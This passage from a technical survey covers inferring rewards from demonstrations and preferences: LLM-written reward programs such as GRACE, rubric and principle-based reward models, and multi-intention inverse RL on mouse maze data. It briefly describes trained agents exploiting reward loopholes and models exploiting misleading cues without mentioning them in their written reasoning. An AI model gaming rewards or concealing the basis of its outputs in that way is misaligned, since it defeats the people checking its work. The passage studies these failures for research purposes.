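A language model can write the structure of a reward program as well as its numbers. The best-known system of this kind is *Eureka* (2023), which designs rewards for simulated robots. It takes a written description of the task, the simulator's source code and a fitness function that measures how well a robot has done the task. The language model writes a batch of reward programs, and the system scores each one with the fitness function. The model then receives the best program and a summary of how training went, and writes a new batch. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), *Eureka*'s rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

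*Eureka* requires a known measure of success, which may be too sparse to learn from, and turns it into a reward that works well for training. This is a design problem rather than an inference problem, since there is no demonstrator whose goals could be inferred. Researchers also disagree about how readable its output is. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) lists Zhou and Li's programs as interpretable but criticises *Eureka*'s for lacking both interpretability and a structure built from reusable parts.

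GRACE, a system developed at Apple by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies a similar search to demonstrations. It doesn't use the true reward or a definition of success. However, in the tests on phones and the tests where one program covers many tasks, the program receives the agent's instruction, such as a request to set a timer. GRACE then has to infer from the demonstrations what carrying out the instruction means, which is easier than inferring the goal from behaviour alone.

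### How GRACE works

In its first phase, GRACE produces a set of initial programs from expert trajectories and negative ones, which usually come from an agent acting at random. A language model reads some of the expert trajectories and writes Python programs that should give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the rest. Most of an expert's states are only steps towards completing the task, so the model can first pick out the states that complete it and move the others to the negative set.

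The second phase improves the programs by evolutionary search, because there is no gradient to follow from one program to a better one. Sapora and colleagues score each program r with the AIRL discriminator, putting the program's output in place of f:

fitness(r) = average of ln D over expert states + average of ln(1 − D) over negative states.

Suppose there is one expert state, in which the agent faces a red ball as instructed, and one negative state, in which it faces a wall. The policy's probability for the action taken is 0.25 in both. Three programs might score as follows:

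| Program | Reward facing the ball | Reward facing the wall | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | ln 0.80 + ln 0.20 = −1.83 |
| B | 1 | −2 | ln 0.92 + ln 0.65 = −0.52 |
| C | 1 | −4 | ln 0.92 + ln 0.93 = −0.16 |

GRACE picks programs to modify with probability proportional to the exponential of their fitness, so it would choose A 10% of the time, B 37% and C 53%. It then prompts the language model to correct the chosen program, showing it some of the states that the program scored badly and the rewards the program gave them. The language model can also write a debugging function, whose output appears in later prompts. GRACE then keeps the best of the old and new programs. The main settings are a population of 20 programs and 100 rounds.

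In one published example of these corrections, an early program for finding an object gave the full reward of 100 whenever the agent was within one square of the object. It also gave the full reward whenever the object disappeared from view, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version gives the full reward only when the object is directly in front of the agent. Otherwise it gives 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the object, or 0 if the object isn't visible. An agent could accumulate this smaller reward by staying near the object, but it would get at most 0.5 per step, or 50 over a 100-step episode, less than the 100 for finishing the task.

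In the third phase, GRACE trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples. An agent trained to maximise a reward is likely to find subtle faults that random behaviour rarely exposes. If the agent learned to stand next to the ball without facing it, those states would become negative examples, and the next round of search would favour programs that score them low. However, a successful agent also reaches states that the expert would approve of, and the basic algorithm labels these as negative too. In the robot tests, the researchers updated the reward only if its fitness was low on the new trajectories.

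GRACE has an optional step that helps when a program separates the examples well but an agent still fails to learn from it. This step gives the language model complete expert trajectories with the reward for each state, and prompts it to make the reward rise steadily towards the goal. This greatly improved learning in a task with two doors. However, the added terms don't have to be potential-based, so they could change which behaviour is best.

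### Results in mazes, on robots and on phones

BabyAI is a set of small grid mazes with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 tasks, three of which they designed themselves in case the published ones were in the language model's training data. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table gives the success rates of agents trained on GRACE's program, on GAIL's reward and on the true reward, which is given only for success.

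| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among other objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door in a given place | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
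| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE matched or beat GAIL on every task and the true reward on 16 of the 20. It can beat the true reward because its programs also reward progress, which makes learning easier. The results on the three new tasks are less encouraging. Agents almost never solved two of them even with the true reward, so those two are a poor test of the programs. In the third, the agent must open the door that matches the key's colour, and GRACE's agents succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% with the true reward. This was the only feasible new task, so the high scores on the published tasks may partly reflect the language model's prior knowledge of BabyAI.

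Sapora and colleagues also plot a quantity labelled "fitness", which reaches 1.0 on BabyAI and on the phone data. They explain that 1.0 means the program gives every expert state a higher reward than every negative state, so the plots show how accurately a program orders the two kinds of state. This can't be the fitness in the formula, which is a sum of log probabilities and never exceeds 0. Programs B and C above would both score 1.0. On new trajectories, this accuracy rose from 0.59 with one expert trajectory per task to 1.00 with eight. An agent may still fail to learn from a reward that orders the states perfectly, as happened on the task with two doors before the extra step.

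Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which a simulated body learns to move. Here GRACE ran its third phase ten times, with about 2,000 language model calls per task. They used GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table gives average returns over five runs. GAIL and AIRL, which learn neural-network rewards, had 200 expert trajectories.

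| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3 | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE matched or beat the neural rewards on Hopper and Ant. The results for Walker varied too much between runs to show which approach was better, with a standard deviation of nearly 600. On Humanoid, both versions of GRACE did clearly worse than the neural rewards. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid body. Both language models are now well behind the best available, so a newer one might do better.

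The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on an Android phone. GRACE learned rewards for setting a timer, running a stopwatch and pausing a stopwatch, using 8 to 12 demonstrations for each. The negative trajectories, about 800 in total, all came from other apps, such as the calculator, which are easy to tell apart from the clock. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards succeeded about as often as agents trained on the true reward. But the plotted success rates for both stay between about 68% and 72% throughout training, so the test had little power to distinguish a good reward from a mediocre one.

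GRACE's known mistakes include some that a reward machine would avoid. In the task with two doors, its programs often didn't check that the agent opened them in the right order. In the sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A GRACE program can store information between steps, but the language model isn't required to use this memory. Sapora and colleagues write that such errors are easy to fix with a suitable negative example, such as a trajectory that opens the doors in the wrong order. The third phase could supply one, but they didn't use it to revise rewards in BabyAI or on phones, where they judged the initial trajectories sufficient.

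Images are a further limit, because it is hard to write a program that recognises a cat from pixels. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the program call an existing image classifier, or leaving one part to a small neural network. The reader could then follow the program's logic but would have to trust the classifier.

### Whether people can read the programs

Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE's rewards as interpretable and verifiable because anyone can inspect the code. They didn't test whether readers could predict an agent's behaviour from a program or find a fault in one. Their evidence is the published programs and counts showing that later programs reuse functions from earlier ones. Reuse probably helps readers, who have to understand each function only once, but the counts don't measure whether readers understand the programs.

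The timer program is a favourable case. It reads the requested time from the instruction and compares it with the digits on the screen. It gives a reward of 100 for a match and otherwise up to 0.9 for opening the right tab and typing the first digits correctly. According to a comment in the code, typing the right time counts as success even if nobody has started the timer, so a user who wants the timer to run can spot the problem at once. Other faults are harder to find. One test searches for text such as "5 minutes 0 seconds" and ignores any hours before it. If the screen read "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the program would give the full reward for a 5-minute timer. This may never happen in the actual app, but to notice the possibility, a reader has to study one pattern in a program of more than 200 lines.

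The program for Hopper is much shorter, but its comments are wrong. Two of the numbers describing the body were usually negative for the expert, so the language model wrote comments describing a "bonus" for negative values. The code instead gives negative values a lower reward. For example, it subtracts 2.5 points when the first of these numbers is −1, but 2 points when it is 1. Someone who relied on the comments would therefore predict the wrong preference. The program also refers to its inputs only by number, so a reader has to look up what "feature 5" measures to understand the code.

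An experiment on a related task suggests that readers often miss such errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions written by a language model for short functions were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

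One such assertion was for a function that checks whether a list contains two numbers closer together than some threshold. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal values, so it would reject a correct answer for a list containing the same number twice.

Some programmers also saw a comment explaining the assertion in plain English, but the comments brought no overall improvement. Inaccurate comments lowered accuracy compared with accurate ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. If the same holds for reward programs, the comments in the Hopper program are worse than having no comments.

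Reading a reward could be harder or easier than this task. The assertions were single statements about small functions, whereas a reward program can run to hundreds of lines and interacts with an agent that searches for its weak points. But someone checking a reward can also run the program on a few hand-made states, such as a screen that shows an hour too many, and compare the result with what they expected. Such checks are quick with either code or a neural network, but with code the reader can also see which line to change.

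### Revision is not yet tracking

GRACE revises its programs automatically, and Zhou and Li's method keeps adjusting its numbers while an agent trains, but in both cases the demonstrations stay the same. The revisions correct an estimate of one fixed goal by testing it against an agent's behaviour. Tracking a goal that changes requires new evidence about the demonstrator. A reward machine gives different rewards as a task moves from one stage to the next, but the machine itself is also fixed. It describes someone who always wants the key first and then the door, not someone who has lost interest in the door.

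If a demonstrator's goal changed, GRACE as published would pool the old and new trajectories and search for one program that gives high rewards to both. In the commuter's case, earlier mornings in the park and later mornings on the road would all count as expert behaviour. An analyst could drop the old trajectories and restart the search from the current programs, which might need fewer changes than starting afresh. Sapora and colleagues didn't test this, and the analyst would still have to decide when to drop the old data.

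Changes are easy to see in code because standard tools can mark every line that differs between two versions. But a language model can rewrite many lines without changing any rewards, while changing a single minus sign can reverse a preference. In one GRACE run, for example, the model reorganised the programs around a new component at about the thirtieth round, and a reorganisation like that may leave the rewards as they were. To find out whether a person's aims have changed, an analyst would do better to run both versions on the same states and compare the rewards, then use the code to explain any difference.

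## Rewards stated in words

A program can compare the digits on a timer, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an answer is honest or polite. A language model can judge an answer by such words directly, so several methods state a reward as a set of named scores or a list of sentences. Most of these methods start from preference data.

### Named scores

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that scores an answer on 19 named qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It passes the prompt and answer through a language model, Llama-3 8B, and computes each score as a weighted sum of the final activations. The training targets come from existing datasets that rate each quality separately. A smaller gating network takes only the prompt as input and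 gives each quality a weight; the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is a maths problem.

Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtract a penalty from each:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × (verbosity score).

Each penalty λᵢ is set so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. The final reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. Suppose that, for a maths prompt, correctness has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, and both penalties are 0.5. A long answer scores 0.8 for correctness, 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity, and a short one scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Without the penalties, the long answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64. With them, the short answer wins by 0.54 to 0.29.

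A reader can follow all of this arithmetic and see which quality decided the result. But neural networks produce both the 0.8 for correctness and the 0.7 that multiplies it, without giving a reason for either. Naming the outputs also did not make the network's internal computation more consistent. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how preferences form from layer to layer and found that the depth at which they form varies much more from one pair of answers to another in ArmoRM than in a reward model with a single score.

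The named scores did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its activations.

### From choices to a list of principles

ArmoRM can only use qualities that somebody has already rated. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, extract the criteria from the choices themselves. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse method (ICAI) starts from the judgements and looks for a list that would reproduce them:

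1. A language model sees two answers and the one that a person preferred, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair in the training data.
2. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm groups the near-duplicates.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
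4. The language model goes through the pairs again and records which answer each principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply.
5. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

A principle that applies to 40 pairs and is right on 28 has a net score of 16 (28 right minus 12 wrong). One that applies to 10 pairs and is right on 9 has a net score of 8, so it ranks lower although it is more reliable. Testing and filtering mattered most. Without these steps, the lists of principles did no better than chance at reproducing preferences that contradicted the language model's own.

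To check a finished list, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model and compare the model's choices with people's choices on new pairs. In one experiment, they extracted lists from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with a list as without one, but this was a weak test because GPT-4o's usual choices already resemble most people's. So they reversed every choice in the data and extracted new lists. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. With 324 pairs in each half, the figures were 34% and 61%. The lists therefore carry information about the choices but leave about a third of them unexplained. The model must also be able to follow a list that conflicts with its usual choices, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists, did no better than chance.

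Rewards stated in words have the same ambiguity as other inferred rewards. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle may match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several different lists of principles may fit those choices equally well.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) finds the criteria by applying a sparse autoencoder to the difference between the embeddings of two answers. The autoencoder learns 32 patterns, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each pattern from five examples, and a second model then uses the name to predict the pattern's value in 300 other pairs. The method drops names that fail this test, whereas the work on reconstructed rewards had no such check. Finally, a regression estimates how much each pattern changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

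Across seven datasets, the named patterns captured an average of 67% of a neural reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some people also explained their choices in writing. At least one active pattern matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for patterns picked at random from the inactive ones.

Stating a reward in words can reveal a problem in the data. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were for harmful content. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 choices in which this pattern was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its overall accuracy did not fall.

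But a correct name can still mislead. In another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with what the prompts asked. Someone who saw only the name and the score might conclude that the participants disliked environmentalism, although three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

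### How much of the accuracy belongs to the list

Most of the later work produces rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025), Xie, Huang and colleagues have a language model write a rubric for one pair of answers, then test whether a judge using the rubric picks the answer that the person preferred. If not, the model revises the rubric, up to ten times. They then select a varied subset of the resulting rubrics, stopping when another would mostly repeat those already chosen. They stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 rubrics, which they grouped under five headings. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) filter rubrics with a similar test, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to images.

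They report that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged answers better with these rubrics than a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs (80.9% against 78.2% on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the earlier test). ArmoRM scored 66.5%. However, the same judges also took the test without any rubrics:

| Judge | No list | ICAI principles | Rubrics of Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
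| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 86.2% | 86.9% |

Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the judge. The 70 pairs add 6.5 points to Qwen3-8B's score and almost nothing to Claude's. The rubrics may still be right, but a high score from a judge using them is weak evidence that they describe anyone's preferences, unless someone has also tested the judge without them.

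### The same words, different decisions

A list of principles also leaves out how to combine them. Suppose a list favours accurate, brief and polite answers, and one answer is accurate but long and rude, while another is brief and polite but wrong. Choosing the answer that satisfies more principles selects the wrong one, whereas putting accuracy first selects the accurate one. A language model given the list might pick either answer, and the list doesn't determine which.

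Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters by changing only how each list was applied, using six language models and three datasets. A language model reading the list and a simple majority vote picked the same answer in 73.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues infer that the language model filled gaps in the list with its own preferences.

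The individual sentences are ambiguous too. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer about 72% of the time. A single model run twice favoured the same answer only 80.5% of the time, so changing the model accounts for about 8 points of the disagreement, and the rest is inconsistency within each model. Several of the models were small, and stronger ones may agree more.

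Better principles help somewhat. Clifford and colleagues' revised procedure, ICAI+, tests each principle on a small sample, discards the worst and has a language model rewrite the mediocre ones after seeing pairs where they succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and their accuracies became almost equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%. An analyst could then use the majority vote, which anyone can check, with little loss of accuracy. A decision tree would be a poor substitute, since it would need at least 2¹⁵ (32,768) leaves to reproduce a majority vote of 31 principles exactly. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instead fits a numerical weight to each rubric. The weights show how much each rubric contributed to a score, but a model must still apply the rubrics.

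*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even precisely drafted legal rules become ambiguous in new cases, and that courts limit the damage by following earlier rulings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly proposes supplementing an AI system's principles with human decisions in example cases. This would probably make the principles more definite, but a reader would have to study the cases as well.

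### Reasons written before a verdict

Generative reward models write a rationale for each pair of answers before giving a verdict. The rationale is easy to read, but it may have little to do with why one answer is better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone has frozen during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is the sympathetic reply's bulleted list.

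Lai and colleagues counted how often a correct verdict came with a rationale that missed the main reason. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, this happened for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's, although the two reward models were almost equally accurate. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. Two reward models are too few to show that bad rationales caused the difference. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was only 5.6%, but this is hard to interpret because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and graded the rationales against them.

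Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke people's written reasons for their verdicts into separate points and checked how many of these appeared in language models' reasons. In one example, the prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 marked down one answer for exceeding the limit. The smaller o3-mini reached the same verdict, but because the other answer had a heading that described it as within the limit. The best of 19 language models recovered only about 40% of the human points. Training a reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons less like people's, and rewarding it for the reasons as well reversed the decline.

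Both studies measure whether a rationale resembles a good one, but neither tests whether it is faithful, meaning that the score depends on it. Indirect evidence gives reason to doubt that it does. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on outcomes can make a language model exploit a misleading cue more often without making it more likely to mention the cue in its written reasoning. For now, a rationale is better treated as a possible explanation of the score than as an established one.

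### Carrying an intent to new objects

Words can also connect a numerical reward to situations that the demonstrations never covered. If someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush, the robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, which is useless when it has to pack modelling clay. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) handles this without changing the reward.

The method first fits a weighted sum of features to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL. A language model (GPT-4o) then compares the demonstrations with reference trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and writes a sentence describing the person's intent, for example "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. The robot treats a relevant object as if it were the training object with the same role, so clay gets the reward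 for a paintbrush, and it treats an irrelevant object as a distraction. Positions and distances stay the same.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects. They measured how often the reward scored the better of two trajectories higher. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% when packing a bag or filling a drawer, and by about 7% when moving a mug or sweeping up a spill. Methods that compared images or words confused paintbrushes with broomsticks and toothbrushes. A version that used the language model without the inferred intent also did worse, largely because it missed relevant objects. GIFT also worked on a real robot arm in two of the tasks.

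The intent sentence helps by adding common sense that the demonstrations lack, but what it adds can be wrong. The commuter's park path is both quiet and green. From the same trips, a language model might infer a wish for quiet and treat a silent alley as equivalent to the park, or infer a wish for greenery and choose a noisy, tree-lined avenue. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred intents vary unpredictably in how general they are, and that GIFT has no way to represent uncertainty about them. The experiments also gave the language model a clean description of every object, which a camera might not provide.

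GIFT adapts to new objects but not to new aims. If the person starts packing books, the robot will keep looking for art supplies until it gets new demonstrations and someone reruns the inference.

### Revising a list when new choices arrive

The simplest revision keeps the words and changes their weights. Movva and colleagues did this for individuals. They started from weights fitted to other people, then used up to 16 of each person's conversations to adjust only the weight for preferring paragraphs to bulleted lists, the preference on which people differed most. This improved predictions by up to 1.1 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

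*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) measured how predictions of a person's choices improve with the number already observed. A language model first proposed ten named dimensions for each type of choice, such as emotional depth for films. About 900 people then made 20 choices each, half of them between films and half between responses to moral dilemmas. A model restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices 7 to 8 points better than one restricted to ten random dimensions, and its predictions improved steadily with more choices. Some participants could also approve or remove the model's inferences after each choice. For films, this did not improve the predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes. People's approval of a description therefore doesn't show that it predicts their choices better.

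Xie and colleagues' method revises its set of rubrics as it processes the data, ten pairs at a time. It adds the new rubrics from each batch to the current set and selects again from the combined pool. But it selects for variety, so it has no rule for dropping an old rubric that recent choices contradict. ICAI+ rewrites principles that fail, though it identifies the failures using the same fixed dataset.

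None of these studies followed people whose preferences changed, so nobody has shown how quickly a written list would catch up or how many outdated sentences would remain. In the closest test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice, but they then extracted a new list from scratch. A proper test would also have to use the same language model to apply the list throughout, because replacing the model will change some decisions even if the list and people's preferences stay the same.

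## Following goals that switch during behaviour

A written list of principles, like a formula or a program, assigns one goal to the person it describes. Suppose the commuter has two goals, and takes the park path on 10% of "hurry" mornings and 80% of "relax" mornings. If the two kinds of morning are equally common, the park accounts for 45% of all trips, and a single fitted reward gives a preference for it of ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2 units. That describes someone who hardly cares which way they go, but the commuter has a clear preference every morning. The predicted probability is off by 35 percentage points on both kinds of morning, and more data won't fix this because 45% is the correct average.

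Methods for agents whose goals switch infer several reward functions, known as intentions, and when the agent switches between them. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that headed for one corner of a grid but sometimes gave up and went back to the start. Fitting a single reward function produced a policy that mixed the two goals, though it more closely resembled heading for the corner.

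Four of these methods use the same recordings of mice, which Rosenberg and colleagues made in 2021. Ten thirsty mice moved freely for seven hours in a dark maze of 127 nodes, 63 of them junctions and 64 dead ends. At each node a mouse could go left, go right, turn back or stay. A port at one dead end supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, and the entrance led to the home cage. Ten other mice, which were not thirsty, explored the maze without a water port.

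### Goals that fade in and out

Ashwood and colleagues introduced dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL) in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022). DIRL builds the reward at time t from a few goal maps:

rₜ(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives every node a reward, and its weight α(t) determines how much the map counts at time t. If a water map gives the port 5 points and a home map gives the entrance 5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the port worth 4 and the entrance worth 1. DIRL assumes the weights change little from one second to the next, since thirst and tiredness build up slowly. It alternates between fitting the maps with the weights fixed and fitting the weights with the maps fixed.

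For the thirsty mice, DIRL found a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about 6 seconds. For the other mice, DIRL found a home map and a map that rewarded much of the maze except home, which Ashwood and colleagues named "explore". In both groups, DIRL predicted held-out trips far better than methods with one fixed reward.

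Two maps and two curves are easy to read, but the height of a weight curve can only be interpreted together with its map, because doubling a map and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged.

DIRL applies the same curves to every trip, and the curves depend only on the time since the trip began, so it needs trips that unfold at a similar pace. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trips. This also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, when it was still learning the maze. The shared curves also hide how individual mice change their goals. If one mouse turns for home abruptly after 5 seconds and another after 7, the fitted weight for water will still decline gradually.

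### Goals that switch suddenly

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the method of Zhu and colleagues, models the animal as having exactly one intention at each step. Intentions switch according to a Markov chain, so the probability of the next intention depends only on the current one. The standard Baum–Welch algorithm uses the whole trajectory to work out how likely each intention was at each step.

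On 200 short trips by the thirsty mice, HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than DIRL. It found one intention that led straight to the water, which the researchers named "thirsty", and one that led back to the entrance, which they named "tired". Mice rarely went from "tired" back to "thirsty". Zhu and colleagues conclude that sudden switches probably describe natural behaviour better than smooth changes do.

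But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference. HIQL also fits its rewards by a different procedure, which beat DIRL's in the simulated grid even when both methods had only one intention. The simulated agent was also designed to switch goals suddenly. Even so, DIRL with a well-chosen smoothness setting recovered the goal of reaching the corner more accurately than HIQL, with an error of 2.97 against 5.58, but it had trouble recovering the goal of giving up.

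HIQL gave more detail about nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. The experimenters swapped the working spout after a mouse had done well for a while. Under the "exploitation" intention, mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. Under "disengaged", they stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure (64% correct). Under "exploration", they changed sides whether or not they had just received water (56% correct). "Exploration" appeared mostly for a few trials after a swap, which supports the name.

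The chain's weakness is that it has no memory. In the maze, it assigns the same probability of losing interest in water to a mouse that has just set out as to one that has just drunk.

### Goals that depend on the past

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, made two changes in their method, SWIRL. The probability of switching depends on where the animal is as well as on its current intention, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. They also cut the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 pieces of 500 steps each instead of selecting similar trips. The trips used for DIRL and HIQL had only about 20 steps, so scores from the two sets of data are not comparable.

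Although SWIRL was not given the locations of the port or the home cage, it found three intentions, which Ke and colleagues named water, home and explore. Both changes improved predictions of held-out behaviour. The full model's segments also made more sense, with visits to the port coming near the end of "water" segments. Simpler versions, including one equivalent to HIQL, switched rapidly and produced some "water" segments in which the mouse never reached the port.

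Under the "explore" intention, arriving at the port earned a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a mouse was there, leaving earned 1.0 and staying only 0.4. This makes sense because the mouse can't drink again for 90 seconds.

It is hard to distinguish a new goal from a memory. A mouse that leaves the port may have lost interest in water, or it may still want water and remember that none is available. Similarly, a reward machine describes fetching a key and opening a door as one goal with two stages, but these could equally be two goals pursued in turn. The researchers might have needed fewer intentions if the state had included the time since the last drink.

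Two locations are not the whole of a mouse's memory either. Versions of SWIRL with three or four predicted behaviour better still. But the number of possible histories grows quickly, with 127² = 16,129 pairs of nodes and over 2 million triples. (A mouse moves only between neighbouring nodes, so fewer than 400 of those pairs can occur, and the practical problem is smaller than the count suggests.)

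### How PRISM divides and refits

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduces PRISM, which learns how much history matters using a small recurrent neural network. The network processes a recording one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. At each step i, it outputs a probability f(i, k) for each intention k. Each intention has its own reward, which the Boltzmann model turns into a policy πₖ.

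| Method | What determines a change of goal | Recordings of thirsty mice | Goals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Time since the start of the trip | 200 similar trips, about 20 steps each | Water, home |
| HIQL | The present intention | 200 similar trips, about 20 steps each | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| SWIRL | The present intention and location | 238 pieces of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |
| PRISM | A learned summary of the recording so far | 238 pieces of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |

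If an observer knew the intention zᵢ behind every step, the log-probability of a recording would be the sum over steps of ln f(i, zᵢ) + ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ), using the policy for intention zᵢ. Nobody knows the intentions, so PRISM uses expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model to the estimates. It begins by dividing each step among the intentions:

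w(i, k) = f(i, k) πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σⱼ f(i, j) πⱼ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Suppose the network gives "hurry" and "relax" a probability of 0.5 each, and the commuter takes the park. The share for "relax" is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89,

and "hurry" gets the other 0.11. On a morning by road, "hurry" gets 0.82 and "relax" 0.18.

With these shares, the quantity to maximise becomes

Σᵢ Σₖ w(i, k) ln f(i, k) + Σₖ Σᵢ w(i, k) ln πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

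The left-hand part involves only the network, and the right-hand part is a sum with a separate term for each intention's reward. PRISM can therefore update the network and each reward independently, without approximation.

PRISM refits a reward by treating the shares as fractions of a demonstration. Suppose the commuter takes the park on five mornings and the road on five. "Relax" receives 5 × 0.89 ≈ 4.44 mornings in the park and 5 × 0.18 ≈ 0.91 on the road, so its probability of choosing the park rises from 0.80 to 0.83. The same calculation gives "hurry" a 0.12 probability of choosing the park.

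PRISM then converts these probabilities into rewards by inverse action-value iteration, a method that Kalweit and colleagues published in 2020 and that HIQL also uses. The method starts from the log-probability of each action, which under the Boltzmann model stands in for its Q-value, and subtracts the part that comes from future rewards:

μ(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. For each action in a state, the reward must then satisfy

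r(s, a) − (average r of the other actions) = μ(s, a) − (average μ of the other actions).

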